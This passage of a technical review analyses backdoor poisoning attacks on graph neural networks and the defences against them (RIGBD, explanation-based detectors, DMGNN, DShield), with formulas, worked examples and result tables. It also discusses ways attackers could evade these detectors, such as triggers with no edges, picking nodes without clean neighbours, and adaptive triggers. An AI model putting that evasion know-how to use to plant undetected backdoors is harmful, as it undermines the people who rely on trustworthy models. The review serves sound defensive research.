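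The score in step 3 is a sum of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_i^k),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p_i$ is the set of class probabilities for node $i$ on the full graph, and $p_i^k$ is the set for the same node on the $k$-th copy. Suppose there are two classes, and a model gives a target node a 95% chance of being in the target class with the trigger and 5% without it. Each copy that lacks the trigger adds $0.9\times\ln 19$, or 2.65, to the node's score. If five of ten copies lack it, the node scores about 13. A clean node whose leading class drops from 90% to 85% in every copy scores only 0.1. Zhang and colleagues, also using ten copies, measured a similar average of 12.7 for UGBA's target nodes on Cora, but their clean nodes with few links averaged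 more than 0.5, higher than the clean node in this example.

### A ten-node ranking

Many detectors need a cutoff that someone has chosen in advance. RIGBD derives its cutoff from the labels, so it does not need to know how many target nodes there are. Number the labelled nodes in order of decreasing score, so that node $k$ has score $s_k$ and label $y_k$. The target class and the threshold are then

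$$y_t=y_1,\qquad \tau=\max\{s_k : y_t\notin\{y_k,\,y_{k+1}\}\}$$

RIGBD flags every node that scores above $\tau$. The ranking below is an invented example with five target nodes, all labeled C.

| Rank | Score | Label | True status | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | C | Target | Yes |
| 2 | 13.0 | C | Target | Yes |
| 3 | 12.2 | C | Target | Yes |
| 4 | 9.8 | A | Clean | Yes |
| 5 | 9.1 | C | Target | Yes |
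| 6 | 7.5 | C | Clean | Yes |
| 7 | 3.0 | B | Clean | No |
| 8 | 2.8 | A | Clean | No |
| 9 | 2.6 | C | Target | No |
| 10 | 0.4 | B | Clean | No |

The top node has label C. The node at rank 4 has a different label, but the next one has label C again, so the search continues until ranks 7 and 8. RIGBD flags six nodes, four of which are target nodes, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 67%. Discarding the flagged node with label A would raise precision to 80% without lowering recall, but the published rule uses only the score after setting the threshold.

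The rule tends to produce high precision because, after the last target node, the search soon reaches two nodes in a row with other labels and stops. If classes are equally common and clean nodes appear in random order, the search flags on average only 0.5 more nodes on Cora, 1.8 on PubMed and 0.1 on OGB-arxiv. Larger numbers of false alarms must come from clean nodes ranked among the target nodes.

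Recall is more fragile, because two clean nodes in a row with other labels can end the search early. Suppose such nodes make up 3% of the upper part of the ranking. A stretch of 40 nodes would contain two in a row about 3% of the time, but a stretch of 565 would do so about 40% of the time.

The rule also flags at least one node on a graph that nobody has attacked. Under the same assumptions, the expected number is between one and three. These false positives do little harm, as Zhang and colleagues found that RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on six clean graphs.

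### What the three theorems cover

Zhang and colleagues' theorems support the idea behind RIGBD, but they provide a much weaker guarantee than the one claimed, which is that the method is theoretically guaranteed to distinguish poisoned nodes from clean ones. The first two theorems assume that a node's features come from a distribution that depends only on its class, that the feature dimensions are independent, and that no feature value exceeds a constant $B$ in absolute value.

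**Theorem 1** concerns a clean node's representation $h_i$ after one layer, before the non-linear function. Its expected value stays the same after random edge dropping, whatever the value of $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[h_i^k]=\mathbb{E}[h_i]$$

In the proof, each neighbour contributes only a fraction $1-\beta$ of the time, but the degrees in the denominator shrink by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. The proof uses the average degree after dropping, but the actual degree varies from copy to copy and the formula divides by its square root, so the equality is only approximate in general.

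**Theorem 2** limits how far the representation in a single copy is likely to stray from that expected value:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\lVert h_i^k-\mathbb{E}[h_i]\rVert_2\ge t\right)\le 2M\exp\left(-\frac{\deg(i)_k\,t^2}{2\rho^2(W)B^2M}\right)$$

$M$ is the number of features, $\deg(i)_k$ is the number of neighbours left in copy $k$, and $\rho(W)$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. The proof assumes that every node has the same number of neighbours.

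The bound correctly implies that well-connected nodes are more stable, but it is too loose to guarantee anything for a typical node. If $t=\rho(W)B\sqrt M$, the greatest length a representation can have under these assumptions, the bound simplifies to $2Me^{-\deg(i)_k/2}$. OGB-arxiv has 128 features and about 14 links per node, so around seven links remain when $\beta=0.5$. The bound is then 7.7, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to fall below 1, a node would have to keep at least 12 neighbours on OGB-arxiv and at least 16 on Cora, which has 1,433 features and about four links per node.

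**Theorem 3** gives the expected number of copies in which the trigger is missing as $K\beta$, assuming that one edge attaches it. With the standard settings, that is ten copies out of 20. The theorem ignores the rule that restores a node's edges when all of them disappear. For a target node with $m$ trigger edges and $c$ clean ones, the expected number of copies that lack the trigger but keep a clean neighbour is

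$$K\beta^m(1-\beta^c)$$

A target node with one trigger edge and one clean edge loses its trigger in only five copies. A target node with no clean neighbours never loses its trigger, so its score reflects only changes inside the trigger. An attacker who knew about RIGBD could choose such nodes on purpose, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

None of the theorems shows that target nodes score higher than clean ones, so that claim rests on experiments and on the assumption that the model is more sensitive to triggers than to any clean neighbour.

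### Recall and precision

Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD on six graphs. They used 80 target nodes on CiteSeer, 160 on Physics, and the usual number on the four standard graphs. Each cell shows recall and then precision for target nodes, in percent.

| Graph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.2 / 94.0 | 96.8 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CiteSeer | 94.7 / 100 | 93.4 / 98.6 | 97.4 / 100 |
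| PubMed | 82.0 / 90.5 | 88.7 / 96.6 | 85.0 / 91.0 |
| Physics | 86.2 / 91.8 | 96.0 / 98.4 | 96.8 / 99.2 |
| Flickr | 69.5 / 98.1 | 98.6 / 97.2 | 97.9 / 100 |
| OGB-arxiv | 84.9 / 90.3 | 95.6 / 96.3 | 90.5 / 93.9 |

These results are strong, especially against DPGBA, which gets past both Prune and OD. Recall is lower than precision in 16 of the 18 cells, as expected from a rule that sometimes stops too soon.

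Zhang and colleagues' table shows a recall of 69.5% for GTA on Flickr, although they write that recall always exceeded 80%. Recall also fell below 80% when they varied the number of DPGBA's target nodes on PubMed, to 75.5% with 80 targets and 66.2% with 240. It is also unclear which nodes they counted. With 40 target nodes in each of five runs, average recall on Cora could only be a multiple of 0.5%, but the table shows 91.2% and 96.8%. They may have left out some target nodes, such as those that already belonged to the target class.

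RIGBD also worked against one-node UGBA triggers, with recall of 84% to 99% and precision of at least 92.9% on four graphs. Results were less consistent on three small heterophilic graphs. With 20 target nodes, recall and precision were 90% and 95% on Wisconsin, 70% and 100% on Cornell, and 80% and 70% on Texas. On Texas, RIGBD identified 16 of the target nodes but also flagged seven clean ones. Attack success still fell from 92.9% to 3.7%, and clean accuracy dropped from 44.4% to 42.9%.

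### Training against the target class

After flagging a set of nodes $V_s$ among the labelled nodes $V_L$, RIGBD trains a new classifier $f$ by minimising

$$\sum_{v\in V_s}\log f(v)_{y_t}+\sum_{v\in V_L\setminus V_s}\ell(f(v),y_v)$$

where $f(v)_{y_t}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. The second sum is ordinary training on the other labelled nodes. The first rewards the model for giving flagged nodes a low probability of being in the target class. If that probability falls from 90% to 10%, the node's term goes from −0.1 to −2.3, and at 1% it reaches −4.6. The trigger stays in the graph during this training, so the model can learn to treat it as evidence against the target class.

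This step matters more than high recall. In a test with DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and made only two copies. Recall was about 17.4%, or roughly 98 of the 565 target nodes. Training against the target class on those nodes still reduced the attack success rate to 1.86%. When they removed those nodes from the dataset and trained a normal GNN, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time.

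Removal did so little because about 467 target nodes remained. Pan and colleagues found that DPGBA needs only 113 on this graph to succeed on 93.7% of triggered nodes. Even a detector with 80% recall would leave 113 target nodes.

Which nodes RIGBD found probably depended more on chance than on how effective their triggers were. With $\beta=0.1$ and two copies, RIGBD drops a single trigger edge at least once with probability $1-0.9^2$, or 19%, which is close to the measured recall. It seems to have caught most of the nodes whose trigger edge it dropped, so the 98 nodes were probably close to a random sample. Zhang and colleagues say their training succeeds because RIGBD finds the most effective triggers first and countering those also weakens the rest. But a random sample can be enough if the triggers are much alike, and Liu and colleagues found that DPGBA's triggers on Cora had almost identical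 features.

Recall improved quickly with more copies, and five were enough to identify most target nodes at a drop rate of $\beta=0.5$. Recall also rose as $\beta$ increased from 0.1 to 0.7, with no loss of precision, but fell slightly at 0.9, when only a tenth of the edges remained in each copy.

Even perfect removal would not be enough, because DPGBA's triggers also work on a GCN trained without any triggers. Its attack success rate was 34.72% on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 14.29% and 2.5% for random guessing. (Random guessing is a rough baseline. A better one would be the share of the same nodes that the model puts in the target class without a trigger.)

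RIGBD reduced attack success on Cora to 0.01% because it goes beyond removal and trains the model to avoid the target class when a trigger is present. This training does not restore the correct predictions, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the defender does not know the true labels of the flagged nodes.

### Later tests

Two groups developing their own detectors, CoGBD and PRAETORIAN, later tested RIGBD against the same three attacks. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, with RIGBD as the defence. Pan and colleagues used the same numbers of target nodes as Zhang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used 10 on Cora and 40 on PubMed, but the same numbers as the others on Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

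| Attack and graph | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 0.0 | 9.7 | 57.7 |
| GTA, PubMed | 0.0 | 2.3 | 77.9 |
| GTA, Flickr | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.6 |
| UGBA, Cora | 0.0 | 13.2 | 92.5 |
| UGBA, PubMed | 0.0 | 11.8 | 95.5 |
| UGBA, Flickr | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPGBA, Cora | 0.0 | 12.4 | 75.5 |
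| DPGBA, PubMed | 0.0 | 1.6 | 95.9 |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 0.0 | 9.8 | 85.7 |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.5 |

Pan and colleagues largely confirmed the original results for these attacks, but Yang and colleagues found that RIGBD failed in most settings. Neither group reported RIGBD's recall or precision, so it is hard to tell whether it failed because target nodes ranked too low or because the search stopped too soon.

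### Does a small attack budget explain the failures?

Yang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD works against large attacks but not against subtler ones. In a test with UGBA, they reduced the number of target nodes from 40 to 10 and a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, and the attack's success rate against RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. Because they changed both settings at once, the test does not show which change caused the increase.

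Other results suggest that a small budget is not enough to cause the failure. When Zhang and colleagues ran DPGBA on Cora with ten target nodes, RIGBD had 90% recall and 90% precision, and the attack success rate was 0.05%. Yang and colleagues used the same attack, graph and number of targets, and measured a success rate of 75.5%. A small budget also cannot explain the results on OGB-arxiv, where both groups ran GTA with 565 target nodes. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.01%, while Yang and colleagues measured 94.64%.

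### Does redundancy in the trigger explain them?

Yang and colleagues explain this failure in terms of large attacks, although their example is a smaller one. They argue that a dense trigger has redundant connections, so it still controls the target node's prediction after some of its edges are dropped. The prediction then hardly changes, and RIGBD misses the node.

This could matter for DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, where Yang and colleagues found that three edges attach each trigger. When $\beta=0.5$, all three are missing in one copy in eight, so a target node loses its trigger in an average of 2.5 of 20 copies, compared with ten if one edge attached it. About 7% of target nodes would never lose their trigger. Target nodes would have considerably lower scores as a result, but most should still stand out. Zhang and colleagues tested triggers with two edges on the same graph, and most target nodes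 still had high scores. With three edges, raising $\beta$ to 0.7 would increase the average to about seven copies.

Redundancy explains the other results less well. On Cora, RIGBD failed against DPGBA even though DPGBA attaches its trigger by a single edge. Once that edge is dropped, connections inside the trigger make no difference. According to Yang and colleagues, both GTA and UGBA use a single trigger node per target on OGB-arxiv, yet RIGBD failed completely against GTA and worked perfectly against UGBA.

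### What happens if the top-ranked node is clean?

RIGBD takes the target class from the label of the highest-scoring node, so one clean outlier can defeat it. Suppose the clean node at rank 4 in the example above had a score of 15. It would move to the top, and RIGBD would take its label, A, as the target class. The next two nodes both have label C, so the search would end at once. RIGBD would flag only the clean node, and recall and precision would both be zero, even though four of the five target nodes still had high scores. The new model would still learn the backdoor.

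A clean node is more likely to outscore every target node when more nodes are labelled. Suppose each clean node has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others. If 10% of clean nodes have labels, OGB-arxiv has about 13,500 labelled clean nodes and Cora has about 210. The chance that at least one of them outscores every target node is then 74% on OGB-arxiv and 2% on Cora. Such a node does no harm if it has the target label, but that is unlikely with OGB-arxiv's 40 classes.

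The results for GTA on OGB-arxiv look like this kind of failure. Attack success was 94.6% with RIGBD and 93.7% without a defence, and clean accuracy differed by only half a percentage point, which suggests that RIGBD flagged almost nothing. The target nodes were probably detectable, because Yang and colleagues found 89% of them on this graph, with no false alarms, when they scored nodes only by how much hiding their features changed their neighbours' predictions.

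Some of the intermediate averages could also come from a defence that either fails completely or works completely in each run. Without a defence, GTA succeeded 97.9% of the time on Cora. If the defence failed completely in three of five runs and worked completely in the other two, the average would be 58.7%, close to the measured 57.7%. Results for the individual runs would show whether this happened.

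In Yang and colleagues' tests on PubMed, though, RIGBD may instead have flagged many clean nodes and trained the model against their correct labels. It lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points under the three attacks, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw a drop of less than 0.1 points on the clean graph, where the rule should flag about three nodes.

A smaller budget makes a clean node at the top more likely, but probably not by enough to explain the UGBA example. If two clean outliers mix at random with 40 target nodes, one of the outliers ranks first 4.8% of the time. With ten target nodes, this rises to 16.7%. For attack success to average 92%, the defense must have failed in nearly every run, so the target nodes probably had much lower scores in that test.

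Liu and colleagues report results for RIGBD that are harder to interpret. Recall and precision are both zero for GTA on Cora and DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, which would happen if a clean node ranked first. But for GTA on OGB-arxiv, they report 100% recall and 0.5% precision. With 160 target nodes, RIGBD would have to flag about 32,000 nodes to get those figures, and in a graph with 40 classes the search could hardly go that far without reaching two nodes in a row with other labels. Liu and colleagues may have used a different cutoff, or also counted the neighbours of flagged nodes.

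A more robust rule could take the most common label among the top ten nodes. In the altered example, that label is still C.

### Triggers that have no edges

RIGBD fails against SPEAR for a more basic reason. SPEAR changes a target node's own features and adds no edges, so no amount of edge dropping can remove the trigger. Pan and colleagues measured these attack success rates, in percent:

| Graph | No defence | RIGBD |
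|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.27 | 62.28 |
| PubMed | 92.84 | 89.95 |
| Flickr | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.56 | 96.61 |

They also removed edges one at a time and found that the predictions of SPEAR's target nodes changed no more than those of clean nodes. That test does not use random dropping, but random dropping should not help, because it can make this kind of trigger stronger. Leaving out self-connections keeps a node's own features out of its representation in the first layer only. In the second layer, they come back through its neighbours. Ignoring the non-linear function and the learned weights, their share of the final representation is

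$$\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\frac{1}{d_i d_j}$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the degrees. If every node has four links, the share is 1/4. If half of the edges disappear and every node has two links left, it rises to 1/2. The altered features then count for twice as much, so the model has even more reason to keep predicting the target class, and the node's score stays low.

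The lower rate on Cora may reflect how common target nodes are. If 10% of clean nodes have labels, target nodes make up about 16% of the labelled nodes on Cora, 9% on PubMed, 4% on OGB-arxiv and 2% on Flickr. Even a random ranking would put a target node first in about one run in six on Cora. The 17.4% experiment suggests that RIGBD's training can work with only a fraction of the target nodes.

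## Detection from a model's explanations and behaviour: poisoned graphs, DMGNN and DShield

RIGBD finds a target node by removing edges and measuring how the node's prediction changes, so it misses triggers made of features. Other detectors examine more of what a prediction depends on. This approach started in graph classification, where the defender must find whole poisoned graphs in a training set.

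Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, presented what they describe as the first backdoor detection and defence method for GNNs. They noticed that poisoned and clean graphs score differently on measures for evaluating explanations of a model's predictions. When a graph's score suggests that it is poisoned, the explanation also shows which part is probably the trigger.

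### What an explainer outputs

An explainer estimates which parts of an input led a model to its prediction. GNNExplainer, the best-known one for GNNs, gives every node and edge a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts these weights, called masks, by minimising

$$L(y,\hat y^S)+\lambda\left(\lVert M^V\rVert+\lVert M^E\rVert+H(M^V)+H(M^E)\right)$$

$M^V$ and $M^E$ are the node and edge masks, and $L$ grows as the prediction on the masked graph, $\hat y^S$, moves away from the original prediction $y$. The other terms keep the masks small and push each weight towards 0 or 1 ($H$ is entropy, which is lowest at those extremes). The nodes and edges with high weights form the explanatory subgraph.

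Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, found that the explanatory subgraph of a poisoned graph often does not match the trigger, although it should in a backdoored model. In one molecule, the edge mask kept all six trigger edges. In a protein graph, the masks kept both trigger and clean parts, and in a citation graph they kept every trigger node but lost most of the trigger edges.

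### Seven metrics and a vote

Downer and colleagues therefore use other information from the explainer as well, including how its loss falls during optimisation. They compute seven metrics for each graph.

| Metric | What it measures | Expected value in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | Highest class probability when the model sees only the explanatory subgraph | Higher |
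| Explainability score | How much more the prediction depends on the subgraph than on the rest of the graph | Higher |
| Connectivity | How densely edges join the subgraph's nodes | Higher |
| Node degree variance | How much the number of links varies across the whole graph | Higher |
| Subgraph node degree variance | The same variation within the subgraph | Higher |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss falls most sharply | Earlier |
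| Curvature | The share of the total fall in loss completed by that step | Higher |

The explainability score is close to Jiang and Li's original idea. It is the change in the model's error when the subgraph is deleted, minus the change when only the subgraph is kept. Suppose a two-class model gives a poisoned graph a 95% chance of being in the target class, and that chance falls to 10% without the subgraph but only to 90% with the subgraph alone. If error is measured as the Euclidean distance from the correct label, the two changes are 1.20 and 0.07, so the score is 1.13. For a clean graph with probabilities of 90%, 70% and 60%, in the same order, the score is −0.14.

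The defender needs graphs known to be clean, 50 in the standard setup, to set the thresholds. A metric counts as positive if it is above the 75th percentile of the clean values, or below the 25th if poisoned graphs are expected to score lower. Small triggers can reverse the expected direction for elbow and curvature, so Downer and colleagues first convert these two metrics to standardised distances from the clean average. They flag a graph if at least a chosen number of metrics are positive.

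### Choosing the number of votes

By construction, each metric is positive for about a quarter of clean graphs. If the seven metrics were independent, 87% of clean graphs would have at least one positive metric, 56% at least two, 24% at least three and 7% at least four.

The following invented example has 80 clean graphs that roughly match those rates and 20 poisoned graphs with four positive metrics on average.

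| Positive metrics required | Poisoned graphs flagged | Clean graphs flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 69 | 100% | 22% | 37% |
| 2 | 19 | 44 | 95% | 30% | 46% |
| 3 | 17 | 19 | 85% | 47% | 61% |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 65% | 72% | 68% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 35% | 88% | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 15% | 100% | 26% |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 100% | 10% |

Requiring each additional vote reduces false alarms but also misses more poisoned graphs. F1 peaks at four votes, where precision and recall are closest. Downer and colleagues instead recommend two votes as a default, which in this example would flag more than half of the clean graphs.

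### Results by attack type

The tests of the detector covered six collections of graphs, including molecules, proteins and networks of film actors. The attacker poisoned 20% of the training graphs. Each headline F1 score, from 85% to 91% depending on the attack, is the best result on any single collection, with the number of votes chosen afterwards. The averages in the table are lower.

| Attack | Best average F1 | Votes required | Average F1 with two votes | Estimated F1 from flagging every graph |
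|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 81% | 3 | 79% | 64% |
| Random subgraph, clean-label | 83% | 1 | 78% | 93% |
| Small natural-looking pattern (Motif-Backdoor) | 74% | 1 | 71% | 73% |
| Gradient-designed edge changes (TRAP) | 79% | 2 | 79% | 72% |
| Random subgraph on unimportant nodes (LIN) | 80% | 2 | 80% | 65% |
| Adaptive attack | 72% | 2 | 72% | 62% |

The last column is this report's estimate, based on the accuracy figures that Downer and colleagues also report. When they required all seven votes, the detector flagged almost nothing, so its accuracy (53% for the random attack and 13% for the clean-label attack) was roughly the share of clean graphs in the test. About 47% and 87% of the graphs must therefore have been poisoned, even though the stated rate was 20%. If $p$ is the share of poisoned graphs, flagging everything gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, or 93% for the clean-label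 attack. That fits the 93.3% they reported for the same attack when they moved the thresholds to the clean median and required only one vote, which should flag nearly every graph.

The invented example also matches the measured scores better if more of the graphs are poisoned. With half the graphs poisoned and the same recall and false positive rate, F1 would be 70%, 76%, 81% and 76% for one to four votes. The measured averages for the random attack were 72%, 79%, 81% and 73%. At the stated rate of 20%, the example's scores would probably be much lower, and the best number of votes would be higher.

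The detector is still useful against four of the six attacks, where its average F1 is 7 to 17 percentage points above the estimate for flagging every graph. There is little evidence that it separates poisoned graphs from clean ones for the other two, the clean-label attack and Motif-Backdoor. For all six attacks, the explainability score alone, which Downer and colleagues used as a baseline to represent Jiang and Li's method, had a lower average F1 than flagging every graph.

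Halving the poisoning rate to 10% reduced the best average F1 by one to four points. In the invented example, with four votes, F1 would drop from 68% to 59%. The smaller measured drop is another sign that the scored graphs did not have the stated mix. Even 10% is far above the share of target nodes in the usual node-level tests.

### The adaptive attack

For the adaptive attack, Downer and colleagues trained a generator to add trigger edges, one at a time, that GNNExplainer would score as unimportant. After each round of training, they retrained a surrogate classifier on the poisoned graphs, so that the edges had to score low in explanations of a model that had already learned the backdoor.

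Average F1 fell to 72%, from 81% for random triggers. This is reasonable evidence that hiding the trigger from the explainer's edge mask is not enough to evade the detector. However, the generator does not directly target the other signals, such as the variation in node degrees or the shape of the loss curve. The attack was also only moderately effective, succeeding 61% to 67% of the time.

Downer and colleagues report F1 and accuracy for whole graphs, but not recall or precision. With only 20 clean graphs for setting thresholds, their detector's best average F1 against random triggers was 76%. The method therefore does not need many clean graphs, but the defender must be sure they are clean.

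A defender with clean graphs could instead use them to repair the model without finding the poisoned ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, show that fine-tuning alone needs many clean graphs. On a protein dataset attacked with GTA, fine-tuning with 20% clean data left attack success rates of 23% to 63%, depending on the type of GNN. Their method, GraphNAD, fine-tunes one copy of the model and then trains the backdoored model to match that copy's internal representations. They report attack success rates below 5% with 3% clean data.

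### From whole graphs to nodes

Explanation-based detection is harder on nodes. XGBD, which Guan, Du and Liu published in 2023, treats a sample as poisoned if the model's loss stays low on the explanatory subgraph alone. *DShield*, which Yu, Ma and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested two versions of XGBD on node-level attacks. On Cora, UGBA still succeeded on 98% of triggered nodes with one version and 81% with the other. Yu and colleagues point out that a GNN may also rely on a small subgraph to classify a clean node. A paper with three citations, for example, has only a small neighbourhood.

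### DMGNN: finding the change that flips a prediction

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For a target node with a single trigger edge, the smallest such change is usually to remove that edge. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea because it should work even if the trigger's features look ordinary.

DMGNN does not test edges one at a time. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to reconstruct data from a noisy version:

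1. Randomly change the connections in the graph over many steps.
2. Train a denoising network to produce a graph that resembles the original but receives a different prediction.
3. Repeat this for each label to find the target class. A trigger should consistently push nodes from other classes into the target class, whereas the important features of an ordinary class should not.
4. Starting from random graphs, use the denoising network to generate candidate triggers that the model assigns to the target class with at least 90% confidence.
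5. For each poisoned node, delete the candidate whose removal gives the highest confidence in some other class.

The training loss in step 2 is

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\mathcal L_c+\mathcal L_d$$

The counterfactual loss $\mathcal L_c$ averages $-\log(1-f_{\hat y})$, where $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability that the new graph keeps the old prediction. Each term in the average is 3.0 if that probability is 95% and 0.05 if it is 5%. The distribution loss $\mathcal L_d$ keeps the new graph close to the original, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

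The table gives attack success rates with DMGNN, in percent, along with the largest loss of clean accuracy on each graph. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 86% to 96% of triggered nodes.

| Graph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | Largest accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| PubMed | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Flickr | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

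In the same tests, Sui and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against RIGBD 5.5% to 12.8% of the time. On Cora, DMGNN kept every attack's success rate below 3% as the share of poisoned training data rose from 1% to 9%.

DPGBA's success rate of 1.4% on Cora is suspiciously low if DMGNN only cleans the training data, because the attack succeeds much more often than that even on a GCN with no backdoor. The difference could be due to Sui and colleagues using another type of GNN by default, but DMGNN probably also removes triggers from the test graph.

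The DMGNN paper reports only attack success and clean accuracy, so the method's recall and precision are unknown for target nodes, trigger nodes and deleted edges. An ablation test gives indirect evidence about precision. Without steps 4 and 5, DPGBA's success rate was still low, but accuracy on PubMed fell by more than 20 points. This suggests that the first set of explanations includes many clean connections as well as the triggers, and that the later steps discard most of these false alarms, although we can't tell from accuracy how many remain.

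DMGNN does not appear to need clean data. But its diffusion process changes only the graph's connections, so it has no obvious way to find a trigger that changes only features, like SPEAR's.

### DShield: comparing models with and without labels

Yu and colleagues use the false labels of target nodes as a clue. They train one model with the labels and another without them, and compare how the two represent the same nodes.

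The first model is an ordinary GNN that contains the backdoor. The second is self-supervised, so it learns from features and edges alone. Its training makes two randomly altered copies of the graph, pulls each node's two representations together and pushes those of different nodes apart. The model must also reconstruct the original features.

When Yu and colleagues plotted the representations on Cora, target nodes in the ordinary model were close to clean nodes of the target class. In the self-supervised model they were far away, because nothing had taught the model to put them together. Yu and colleagues call this mismatch semantic drift. For each pair of nodes with the same label, they measure it as

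$$D_s=\max(D_{\text{ssl}}-D_{\text{sl}},\,0)$$

where $D_{\text{ssl}}$ is the distance between the nodes in the self-supervised model and $D_{\text{sl}}$ is the distance in the ordinary one. If a target node and a clean node are 6 units apart in the first and 1 in the second, their discrepancy is 5. For two clean nodes with distances of 1.5 and 1, it is 0.5.

Semantic drift should be weak in a clean-label attack because the labels are correct, so DShield also looks for over-emphasised attributes. It uses the gradient of the ordinary model's loss to find the features that support each node's label, then computes a second distance, $D_a$, from how much these features differ between nodes. Target nodes with altered features tend to depend on the same few values and form a separate group.

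DShield combines the two distances, giving more weight to the one that varies more. For each label, a clustering algorithm then searches for a single dense group containing more than half of the nodes, and the nodes outside that group become candidates.

Every class has some unusual clean nodes, so this step alone could raise many false alarms. DShield reduces them by working out which class is the target. It gives each class $y$ a suspicion score $s_y$ based on how far its candidates lie from its other nodes, and treats the class as a target if

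$$\frac{|s_y-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{\operatorname{MAD}(s)}>\beta$$

where MAD here stands for the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the scores from their median. (The printed formula has the inequality the other way round, which would select the normal classes.) Candidates in all other classes go back into the clean set. Suppose DShield has found all ten target nodes on Cora, along with 54 clean nodes spread evenly over seven classes. Keeping only the candidates in the target class leaves about eight false alarms and raises precision from 16% to 56%.

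In a final step similar to RIGBD's, DShield trains a new model on the remaining nodes and penalises it for predicting the target class on flagged nodes.

### Results on dirty-label and clean-label attacks

Yu and colleagues use the term "dirty-label" for attacks that change labels. GCBA and PerCBA are clean-label attacks that alter the features of existing nodes. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, without a defence and with DShield.

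| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 96.2 → 0.7 | 96.5 → 0.7 | 95.2 → 0.5 | 52.1 → 0.9 |
| UGBA | 97.5 → 1.3 | 93.3 → 2.2 | 94.8 → 3.5 | 99.4 → 0.0 |
| DPGBA | 96.2 → 2.7 | 87.4 → 0.0 | 19.9 → 0.3 | Not reported |
| GCBA (clean-label) | 81.7 → 1.1 | 78.9 → 1.9 | 60.5 → 1.7 | 26.8 → 0.0 |
| PerCBA (clean-label) | 84.9 → 3.4 | 100.0 → 8.1 | 7.1 → 0.0 | 18.1 → 0.0 |

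These results cover a wider range of attacks than those for most other detectors. The clean-label results on Cora and PubMed are especially useful because the attacks were strong without a defence. The larger graphs are a weaker test of defence against clean-label attacks, since PerCBA rarely succeeded there even without one. The defence clearly failed against GB-FGSM, a dirty-label attack with a single trigger node, which still succeeded on 36% of triggered nodes on OGB-arxiv.

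The defence needs both kinds of discrepancy to stop both UGBA and GCBA. When Yu and colleagues left feature reconstruction out of the self-supervised training, UGBA's success rate on Cora rose to 64%, while GCBA's stayed near zero. When they skipped the step that compresses the important features before measuring distances, GCBA's success rate rose to 75% and UGBA's stayed near zero.

DShield usually lowered clean accuracy by less than three points, but under the DPGBA attack clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.3% on Cora and from 85.2% to 81.6% on PubMed. The cause could be false alarms or the penalty in the final training, whose effect can spread to clean neighbours.

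Yu and colleagues also designed attacks to evade DShield. One trains its triggers so that target nodes resemble clean nodes of the target class even in a self-supervised model. On Cora, DShield reduced this attack's success rate to 4.4% but also lowered accuracy by seven points. On PubMed, it reduced the success rate only to 32.6%. That remaining success may not come from a backdoor, because the same triggers succeeded 40.2% of the time on a PubMed model trained without any triggers.

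### What DShield needs to know

DShield needs no clean data or advance knowledge of the target class, but it must infer that class correctly. If it picks the wrong one, it puts the real target nodes back into the clean set and penalises the model for learning correct labels.

This inference is least reliable when there are few classes. Suppose nobody has attacked PubMed and its three classes have suspicion scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The median is 1.1 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, so the third class is three such deviations above the median. With $\beta=2.5$, the value in Yu and colleagues' sample commands, DShield would treat it as a target class. They do not report how often this happens on unattacked graphs.

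The only detection result they publish is a curve of F1 against $\beta$ on Cora, without separate figures for recall and precision. The scores are for target nodes, which they call poisoned nodes. As $\beta$ increases, F1 first rises because fewer ordinary classes count as targets, then falls because even the real target class no longer stands out.

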